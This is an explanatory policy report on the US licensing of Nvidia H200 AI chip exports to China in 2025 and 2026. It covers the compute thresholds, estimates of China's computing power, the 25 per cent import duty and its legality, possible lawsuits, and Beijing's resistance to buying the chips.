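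The MI325X has a TPP of 20,918, which is 0.4 per cent below the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, and the B200 exceeds both. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it appears to have chosen these products first and then set the limits to fit them. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the two thresholds as proxies for a chip's ability to train advanced models.

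The memory limit covers GDDR as well as HBM, so replacing HBM with GDDR, as in the B30, would not exempt a chip from it. Exporters must also report each product's link speed, memory capacity and power consumption. BIS set no ceiling on any of these, although link speed was one of the two criteria in its original test.

These rules would make it hard for Nvidia to sell another chip designed for China, as it did with the H20. A chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rules. Exports of each product to China, measured in TPP, also cannot exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch, so a chip made only for China could not be exported at all.

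BIS said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". China could double or triple its compute without breaching that standard. In 2022, Sullivan aimed for the largest possible lead, a goal that would have ruled out almost any sale that helped China.

### From chips to national totals

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same processing speed as an H100. It also has more memory, but the conversion ignores memory, as TPP does, and so understates how well the H200 runs models.

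News reports have put the limit at 75,000 H200s for each of about ten approved Chinese buyers, or 750,000 H100e in total. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gives a higher limit of up to 100,000 per company, or a million for ten. Both totals are ceilings. The first chips arrived only in August 2026, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by November. James adds that most of each company's allowance has to stay outside mainland China. Chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, would add to a Chinese company's compute but not to the compute in mainland China.

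The January rule's cap gives a similar total. CNAS calculated that half of American H200 shipments would be almost 900,000 chips, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* used 890,000. These figures depend on estimates of Nvidia's American sales, because the company does not publish sales by model. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate of around 2 million H200s sold in the United States, which would put the cap at about a million.

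Whether 750,000 is a lot depends on how much computing power China has. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the national total, which implies about 2 million in all. The smuggling estimate comes from repeated simulations based on indictments and press investigations of diverted chips, and on reports of how much Chinese resellers were handling. Its 90 per cent range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected, which also makes China's total uncertain.

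ChinaTalk has also tried to estimate China's total compute from demand, by adding up what uses such as business software and surveillance would require. The estimate depends on a guess about what share of China's chips is running at any moment. The central guess is 20 per cent, and changing it by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of the H200 sale.

Chinese production is easier to estimate. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by their performance. They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. They rate Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at half an H100 and a seventh of a B300, Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chip. If all of Huawei's chips performed as well as the Ascend 950, its 2026 output would be about 750,000 H100e, equal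 to the sale at the reported cap.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then estimated which Huawei chips were available to fill them. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, and one approved buyer's 75,000 H200s would nearly match its computing power.

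| Yardstick | H100e | Size of 750,000 H200s by comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in China, end of 2025 | about 2 million | 0.4 times | Epoch AI |
| H20s imported before April 2025 | 220,000 | 3.4 times | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | about 750,000 | equal | Somala and Bye |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 9 times | Cottier and Bye |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 15 to 21 million | 0.04 to 0.05 times | Somala and Bye, Cottier and Bye |

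Estimates of the Nvidia B300's computing power depend on the number format used. Cottier and Bye rate it at about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), while Somala and Bye's comparison with the Ascend 950 implies about 3.5. Blackwell chips like the B300 have dedicated hardware for 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 lack, so their lead over those chips grows as developers move to shorter formats.

### Why estimates of the effect differ

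In January CNAS said that 900,000 H200s would be more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. IAPS estimated that the full allowance would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent against its projected 2026 baseline. That percentage makes sense only if the baseline is the compute China would otherwise add in 2026, about 350,000 H200s' worth. Measured against all the compute China already has, the increase is under 50 per cent.

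Somala and Bye's September figure for Huawei is roughly twice the Chinese output implied by either January calculation. If they are right, the sale would about double China's new compute for the year instead of tripling it. That is still a very large addition, but critics who quote the early percentages are overstating it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes assumptions generous to Huawei, including 2 million chips made in 2026, and still concludes that the company would produce only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power that year and 2 per cent in 2027. Somala and Bye reach about the same ratio for 2026, 25 to 1 in Nvidia's favour, based on fewer but more powerful Huawei chips.

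If Huawei makes 750,000 H100e and Nvidia makes 25 times as much, selling 750,000 H200s to China doubles China's new supply and only slightly reduces what Nvidia has left for other customers. The ratio falls from 25 to 1 to about 12 to 1. This calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and counts all of Nvidia's remaining output as American, although many of its customers are elsewhere.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives a wider range of outcomes. It estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the arithmetic format. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Opponents of the sale often cite the lowest figure, but it assumes that China buys H200s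 in enormous numbers, which BIS's cap rules out, at least on paper. The Institute for Progress also estimated that selling the B30A would shrink a 31-fold American advantage to less than fourfold.

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the institute's production estimates of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. Somala and Bye's numbers would give Huawei about 214,000. These analysts disagree about how much Huawei produces, but they agree that it is at most a few per cent of American output.

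The gap in compute already in use is much smaller than the gap in production. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's as of November 2026. One likely reason is that China's installed compute includes the Nvidia chips it has bought and smuggled over the years, while its production figure counts only Huawei's chips.

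### What a Chinese lab could do with the chips

One buyer's allowance of 75,000 H200s, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would pass BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations for controlling model weights in just over 15 days of continuous use. Real training runs are slower, but the allowance is still enough to train a large model.

Labs need compute for much more than the final training run, including experiments to find out which designs work and serving the finished model to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and split its compute use that year about evenly between research and serving users. A million H100e would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

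A Chinese company could therefore build a model that matches an American one in tests and still be unable to offer it to as many people, or let it work for as long on each task. The H200's memory bandwidth would help with this. H200s use more electricity than Blackwell chips for the same work, but China has plenty. That is part of why Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council, called the export decision "possibly decisive in the AI race" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

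The best Chinese models are now months behind the best American ones. Wang estimates six to nine months. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, said that China's top models trailed by "several months or more". Two later press accounts disagree about whether the gap is closing. In September, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, described Chinese labs catching up with less compute. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that they could fall as much as nine months behind. Some of this disagreement is probably due to timing, since the gap widens when an American lab releases a new model and narrows when a Chinese lab responds.

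Compute is one of several things holding Chinese labs back. Chan also points to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Permission to buy 75,000 H200s therefore mostly helps large companies that can afford them, such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and does little for start-ups that cannot.

### Military use

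There is public evidence that China's armed forces use Nvidia chips, but it is limited. In January 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese tender documents showed military bodies, state AI institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. The evidence is clearer for chip design software. Cadence, an American company, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List for its supercomputing work.

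These cases show that military institutions want American technology and can get some of it. Neither case involves the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier model.

IAPS argues against the H200 sale because it predicts that sales to civilian companies will also help prohibited military users, since American officials cannot realistically control who uses the chips or for what. Checking is known to be difficult, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed users in China. Cloud companies are a particular problem because they rent the same chips to many customers.

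The armed forces can also benefit without using the chips. Several Chinese developers release open models, which a military unit can run on its own hardware. Refusing to sell H200s to Tencent will not stop the military from getting a few hundred chips, because smugglers can supply that many. But the quality of the best model available to it depends on how good China's civilian labs become. The military argument for denying chips therefore depends on the general argument that chip sales bring Chinese AI closer to the frontier.

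### What American buyers give up

TSMC makes the H200 with a process closely related to the one it uses for Blackwell chips such as the B300, and both chips need HBM and advanced packaging. A B300 contains two processor dies, each about the size of the single die in an H200, and 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the H200. The silicon and memory needed for 750,000 H200s would therefore be enough for about 375,000 B300s.

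Those B300s would provide as much computing power as 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. If factories are full and TSMC and the memory makers can switch between products, American customers would lose 25% to 75% more compute than China gains. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that analysts fear a net loss of computing power for the United States.

If there is spare manufacturing capacity, or if Nvidia is selling H200s it has already made, sales to China take no chips from American buyers. BIS requires exporters to certify that these sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. CNAS calls the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". This certification is especially hard to check, because an official would need to know what TSMC would have made instead.

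### Efficient training and Chinese chips

Better engineering can replace some of the missing compute. Osmonbekov reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models. This technique, called distillation, spares a developer some of the work of training from scratch. Analysts told her that Chinese labs had also progressed by becoming more efficient.

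Chinese labs' efficiency weakens the case for denying them chips, but it also makes each chip sold to them more valuable. Suppose a Chinese lab needs a third as much compute as an American lab for the same model. America's sevenfold lead in compute then shrinks to an effective lead of a little over twofold, and each H200 sold to that lab does the work of three in an American lab. American labs can adopt any technique that Chinese labs publish, which would restore some of the lead. Chinese labs may also find it harder to distill American models, and would then need more compute of their own. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the pressures on them.

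Chinese chips reduce the effect of a sale only if buyers can get enough of them. The best evidence on their quality is mixed. The Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX has reported that its Tiangai 300 outperforms the H200 on selected benchmarks, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But companies choose which benchmarks to publish, and selected results are weak evidence of how well a chip would train a large model across thousands of chips. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, China's most widely available strong chip in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. A buyer could make up this modest advantage with more Huawei chips.

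In 2026 those extra chips were not available. The 910C had sold out by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. A month later Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). An H200 sold in these conditions adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei.

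The shortage may not last. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month with less than half of its advanced capacity, and that China is on track to meet a large domestic demand for them. The limit would then be the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that each die needs, as in AEI's forecast. If Chinese firms learn to make HBM in quantity, Huawei could fill many of the orders that now go to Nvidia, and each H200 sold would add less to China's total computing power.

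## Licences to China and the government's share of sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China. The government then began charging for export permission, at first through an informal agreement with two companies. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Since January 2026 the government has charged through a tariff and a licensing rule that work together.

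### From a ban to a 15 per cent share

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that in July 2025 the administration dropped its objection to H20 sales to China, three months after raising it, and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales, and AMD agreed to do the same for its MI308.

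Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, quotes Trump as saying that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something". Trump also called the H20 "obsolete", as he later called the H200. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Nvidia's H20s went from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States, so American customs officers could not collect anything. Bessent was more confident and called the deal a "beta test" that could spread to other industries, according to a separate Fortune (2025) report.

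Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on 8 December, after weeks of discussion with his advisers. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), he said that Nvidia could ship only to "approved customers" and that he had told Xi Jinping, who responded favourably. The government would take 25 per cent, though the Congressional Research Service notes that Trump did not specify of what. He promised the same approach for AMD, Intel and other companies.

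The White House would also collect the money in a new way, by charging an import tariff when each chip entered the United States for a security review before going on to China. heise's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, says the chips would take this route to get around the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

### How one H200 reaches China

Suppose Nvidia has agreed to sell an H200 to Tencent for a data centre in Shenzhen. Nvidia applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence and includes the certifications listed in the bureau's January rule. If the application lacks them, BIS reviews it under a presumption of denial, as it did before the rule.

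Nvidia certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them anywhere in the world. The promise about delays covers all of Nvidia's advanced chips, so a Chinese order for H200s has to wait if it would hold up an American order for Blackwells. But BIS allows for "normal lead times", so if American customers normally wait several months for a Blackwell, a wait of that length does not count as a delay.

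Nvidia reports its American sales of the H200 to BIS, which caps exports of the chip to China at 50 per cent of those sales. The total includes sales from when the H200 was one of Nvidia's best chips, so the cap leaves plenty of room for Chinese orders even if American buyers have moved on to Blackwell.

The remaining certifications concern the customer. Nvidia confirms that the chip is not for military or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List is involved in the sale or will use the chip remotely. The rule uses BIS's own definitions of military buyers, not the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, so Tencent can be on that list and still qualify. Tencent describes its physical security and how it screens its cloud customers. Nvidia passes this on to BIS with a list of any cloud customers from China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

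BIS also bars buyers that rent out computing power from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this rule would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from training a model on H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as it does with many of its models. The rule would be hard for BIS to enforce, because an outsider who downloads a model cannot easily tell which chips its developer used.

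BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That allows only about 17 minutes per application, even though applicants have to document the state of the world's chip factories.

Even if BIS and the other departments approve the licence, TSMC's factory in Taiwan cannot send the H200 straight to Shenzhen. BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States and still presumes denial for shipments from abroad, so Nvidia brings the chip to the United States first. BIS also still presumes denial for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. This is difficult to reconcile with James's report that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, unless the chips stay in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China.

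Nvidia pays a duty of 25 per cent of the H200's value when the chip enters the United States. Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11,002, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to adjust imports that threaten national security. The White House (2026) gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips the duty covers. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products and public bodies, and for any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks will strengthen the American supply chain. Nvidia therefore pays the full duty on an H200 bound for Tencent but nothing on one that stays in a Texas data centre.

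Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the duty through a refund called drawback. The government allows no drawback on these chips, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). Companies can also usually avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory, until they ship them abroad. BIS prevents this for these chips by requiring the laboratory tests to take place inside the customs territory.

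An independent, US-headquartered laboratory then tests a sample from the shipment. It measures processing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed to confirm that none exceeds the figures in Nvidia's application. The test could catch a Blackwell disguised as an H200, but it does not check who the customer is. A laboratory in Taiwan could do it just as well. According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the government requires a review on American soil so that it can collect its 25 per cent share.

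Nvidia sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS and can then export the chip. The chip must also go through Beijing's own approval process before it can enter mainland China.

### The approved buyers

By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, and had capped each at 75,000 chips, according to Quartz. Lenovo and Foxconn had permission to act as distributors, so Chinese customers could order through them instead of directly from Nvidia. No chips had yet arrived, because Beijing had not let the companies buy them.

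Washington then relaxed its own restrictions further. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that a broader group of buyers was receiving licences. The same week, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first significant deliveries came in August, but Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

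The forecast was too cautious. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia between Huang's resignation and his return, announced that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

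Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as a decision to stop testing Washington's patience. BIS had just issued its rule on remote access, and Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls on the day of Kress's announcement. But less than two weeks earlier, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. If that is even roughly right, a simpler explanation may be that Nvidia had little reason to send more.

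### What a sale of 75,000 chips is worth

Nvidia has not published the price it charges licensed Chinese buyers, so the best available figures are from the Chinese resale market. AsiaOne reported that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at roughly 250,000 yuan a chip, or about $38,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October at 437,350 yuan each, about $66,000. Both prices probably include a reseller's profit, and the server price also covers the rest of the machine, so Nvidia's own price is likely lower.

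The table applies these prices to one buyer's allowance of 75,000 chips, assuming that the duty is 25 per cent of the price and that Nvidia bears all of it.

| | At $38,000 a chip | At $66,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $2.85 billion | $4.95 billion |
| Government receives | $0.71 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Nvidia keeps, before its costs | $2.14 billion | $3.71 billion |

After agreeing to the 15 per cent deal, Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass on all or any of the charge. A shortage makes it easier to pass the charge on. If Nvidia added the whole duty to a price of $38,000, the buyer would pay $47,500 a chip. Resellers were asking more than twice that in October, over $110,000 a chip in a complete server, so a buyer with a licence for 75,000 H200s would still be getting a bargain. Dong expects Chinese companies to accept the extra cost in exchange for access to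 the chips.

The government could also receive less than a quarter of the price, because customs duty applies to the value the importer declares. The importer may declare a lower value for a chip going to a laboratory than for the same chip being sold to Tencent.

At $38,000 a chip, ten buyers with full allowances would bring the government about $7 billion. The $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Kress reported for the quarter would have brought in at most $600 million. At the two resale prices, those sales represent only 36,000 to 63,000 H200s, which fits AsiaOne's report that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, but not the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The duty on 600,000 chips would be $5.7 billion at the lower price, more than twice Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of those chips as sold, or the two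 unnamed people who gave the number may have been wrong.

The US government bears the least risk of the three. It collects the duty when a chip enters the United States, before Beijing decides whether to admit it. Without drawback, the refund of duty on re-exported goods, the government keeps the money even if Beijing refuses, and the loss falls on whoever owns the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

### Is the charge legal?

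The dispute over whether the charge is legal involves two statutes and a clause of the Constitution. Dong, a former litigator who now works for a legal advocacy group, thinks the charge is illegal under both the 2025 and the 2026 arrangements. The Congressional Research Service takes no position and finds plausible arguments on both sides.

The Export Control Reform Act provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The 15 per cent deal was very hard to defend under this rule, since Trump had described the payment as the price of permission. The 2026 version is easier to defend, because BIS charges nothing for the licence and customs collects a tariff under a different law. The government can also argue that the tariff and the licences do not match perfectly, since the tariff might apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would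 not apply to chips made in America and exported to China.

Dong responds that the government has only changed where it collects the payment. The duty is likely to apply only to chips going to China under a licence, so it works as a charge for using the licensing system. Much depends on how broadly a court reads "in connection with". The Congressional Research Service found no judicial decisions on this part of the law as of March 2026, so the outcome is hard to predict.

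The administration's use of Section 232, a tariff law, has some support from the Supreme Court. In 1976 the Court held that the law allows a president to charge fees on imports. In February 2026 it ruled that another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, did not authorise tariffs, and remarked in passing that Section 232 did.

Section 232 lets a president adjust imports only if they threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary found such a threat because American factories cannot meet the country's demand for chips. The duty exempts almost every chip for American use, so it does little to fix this. It applies instead to chips that enter the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service writes that critics could see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

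The administration could logically reply that a chipmaker can avoid the duty by manufacturing in the United States, which the Commerce Secretary's finding would encourage. But Trump agreed to take a share of the H20 sales four months before the Commerce Secretary reported any threat, so it is hard to believe that the threat is the reason for the charge. Still, courts have usually deferred to presidents on tariffs, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have weakened that habit.

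The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has read the ban broadly, striking down taxes on the shipping documents for exported goods and on insurance for export voyages because they burdened the act of exporting. It has allowed general taxes, such as a tax on company profits, that exporters pay like everyone else.

Sending the chips through the United States lets the administration say that it is taxing an import, but it also makes the charge easier to challenge as a tax on exports. In the 2025 deal the chips went directly from Taiwan to China, so the government could argue that they were never exports from an American state. Since January 2026 every licensed H200 has left from the United States, having entered the country only to be sent on to China. Dong therefore thinks the constitutional argument against the 2026 version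 is stronger. The government may also charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee has to reflect that service, and a quarter of the chip's value clearly does not reflect the cost of processing a licence.

Congress could settle the statutory disputes by amending the two laws, but it cannot authorise an export tax, because the Export Clause binds Congress as well as the president.

### Who could sue

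A court can rule on the charge only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning that it can show the government's action caused it a specific harm that a ruling would put right. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs because they pay the charge, but they have good reason not to sue, since the government could refuse the licences if they won.

Dong thinks many others could sue. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei now face competition from the H200. American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can buy chips instead of renting them, and American AI developers face better-equipped rivals. Other buyers of Nvidia chips may pay more or wait longer. All these plaintiffs would argue that the licences harmed them and that the government granted the licences only because of the payment.

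A ruling against the payment would help Huawei or an American cloud company only if it also cancelled the licences. The government could ask the court to cancel the payment but leave the licences in place, or it could issue new licences without the payment. Either way, the plaintiffs would win the case but be no better off.

States have a different argument because they object to the charge itself. If Nvidia bears the duty, its profits fall, and so does the tax it pays to states such as California. If a state taxes profits at 9 per cent and Nvidia makes 5 per cent of its sales there, a duty of $710 million on one buyer's chips would cost the state about $3.2 million. The amount is small, but the Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenue as grounds for a state to sue. The government would answer that without the licences there would be no Chinese profits to tax. Dong's reasoning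 is that the charge harmed the state, not the licences, so the fair comparison is with free licences.

Two shareholders filed the earliest lawsuit against Nvidia on the day Trump signed the proclamation, according to Montgomery's *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (2026). They asked a Delaware court only for company records on the payments. In a smuggling prosecution in Houston, the judge ordered the Justice Department to produce internal White House records about Trump's chip deals, but withdrew the demand in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Neither case asked a court to decide whether the charge is legal.

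### Should a regulator profit from the sales it approves?

Even a lawful charge might be bad policy. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, argues that officials should judge chip exports on "the best national security analysis available", and that considering revenue is a serious mistake. If the government earns money from each approval, it has a reason to approve sales it should refuse. The Tax Policy Center made a similar complaint about the 15 per cent deal, saying it might harm both the economy and national security.

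Bessent defended the 2025 deal by saying that the H20 raised no national security concerns. On that view, the government might as well get something for the taxpayer from sales it has already judged safe. But BIS has no reason to require a licence for a harmless chip, and if a chip is dangerous enough to need one, the payment does nothing to reduce the danger. The defence works best for chips between these two cases, which officials think are acceptable to sell on balance despite some harm to the country, because the charge gives the public some compensation.

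It is harder to establish whether the money has influenced decisions. Trump's remark about Huang paying "something" suggests that he would not have allowed H20 sales without a payment. But the administration has refused sales that would have raised a lot of money. It approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, and it has not allowed any sales of Blackwell to China, though Blackwell would sell for more. The sums are also small for a government that owed $37 trillion in 2025, and they go to the Treasury, not to BIS. The temptation to approve sales is mainly political, since a president can present the payments as a good deal for the country.

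One benefit of the charge is that it gives the government a little more reason to catch smugglers, who don't pay it.

The charge is a crude security tool. The rate is the same for a retailer and for a company on the Pentagon's list, so it does not steer chips towards safer customers. It also does not reduce the number of chips China buys as long as buyers will pay far more than the licensed price. It works against the aim of those who support the dependence argument, because it makes American chips more expensive in the market where they want Nvidia to beat Huawei. This hardly matters during a shortage, but if Chinese factories catch up with demand, the charge will make it easier for Huawei to undercut Nvidia.

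## China's refusal to buy and the argument for keeping it dependent

The dependence argument assumes that Chinese firms will buy American chips when Washington allows it. Washington allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025 and of the H200 in January 2026. Both times Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government held back their purchases.

### How Beijing discouraged purchases

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington dropped its objection to H20 sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. It asked whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off, and cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. Trump's AI Action Plan, published eight days earlier, had also proposed using location features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any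 backdoor or kill switch, and nobody has published evidence of one. Location checks are a sensible way to catch smugglers, but proposing them gave Beijing a reason to distrust the H20.

The *Financial Times* reported that senior Chinese officials were insulted by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers hooked on American technology, and that regulators then pressed companies harder to do without the H20. In August, according to Bloomberg, officials asked companies why they needed H20s when Chinese chips were available, and urged them to avoid using H20s for government work.

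Next, on 15 September 2025, China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. The case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, which China had approved on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator did not explain the breach in detail, but after that approval the United States barred Nvidia from selling those customers its best products. Nvidia may therefore have broken the Chinese condition by obeying American law.

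In the same week Beijing widened its campaign beyond the H20 to another chip Nvidia had designed for China. City AM's *Nvidia boss tells China ‘We won’t operate where we’re not wanted’* reported that officials had called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to describe how competitive their own AI processors were. Regulators concluded that Chinese chips now matched the Nvidia products on offer and that domestic factories could meet demand. In November, according to Reuters, Beijing told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects in early construction to remove foreign ones.

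These steps sharply reduced Nvidia's sales. The company sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. American restrictions explain most of that quarter, but not the next one, when Nvidia had permission to sell H20s and sold only about $50 million worth. The software company VectorShift, in its summary of Nvidia's earnings call, attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

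Beijing treated the H200 much the same way. Within days of BIS's January 2026 rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let the chip in. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, but none had arrived by May.

### The H200s that reached China

Probably tens of thousands of H200s had reached mainland China by December 2026. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Several other internet companies received similar numbers during the autumn. Intermediaries brought in more by indirect routes, though nobody has published a count.

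Beijing limited both how many H200s Chinese companies could buy and what they could use them for. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some for training, but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference, according to an AsiaOne report citing the technology publication The Information. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000 chips, about a quarter of the 750,000 that Washington was reportedly willing to license.

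Many of the remaining chips went to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in the city, which could not power them. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips would need roughly 750 megawatts before cooling, or 7 to 8 per cent of Hong Kong's peak electricity demand.

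The table follows Nvidia's sales of its main AI chips to China. The April 2025 figure comes from Nvidia's own results.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Sales to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, before Washington required licences | Nvidia |
| July 2025 | No H20s to customers based in China | TechRadar |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | VectorShift |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family | AsiaOne |
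| January 2027 (forecast) | None | AsiaOne |

Nvidia's August 2026 outlook left out the licensed sales to China that followed because the company is deliberately cautious in its forecasts for that market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia assumed zero for China in all its forecasts and would treat any sale as a bonus, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. The forecast after the November halt is different because Kress also said that shipments had stopped.

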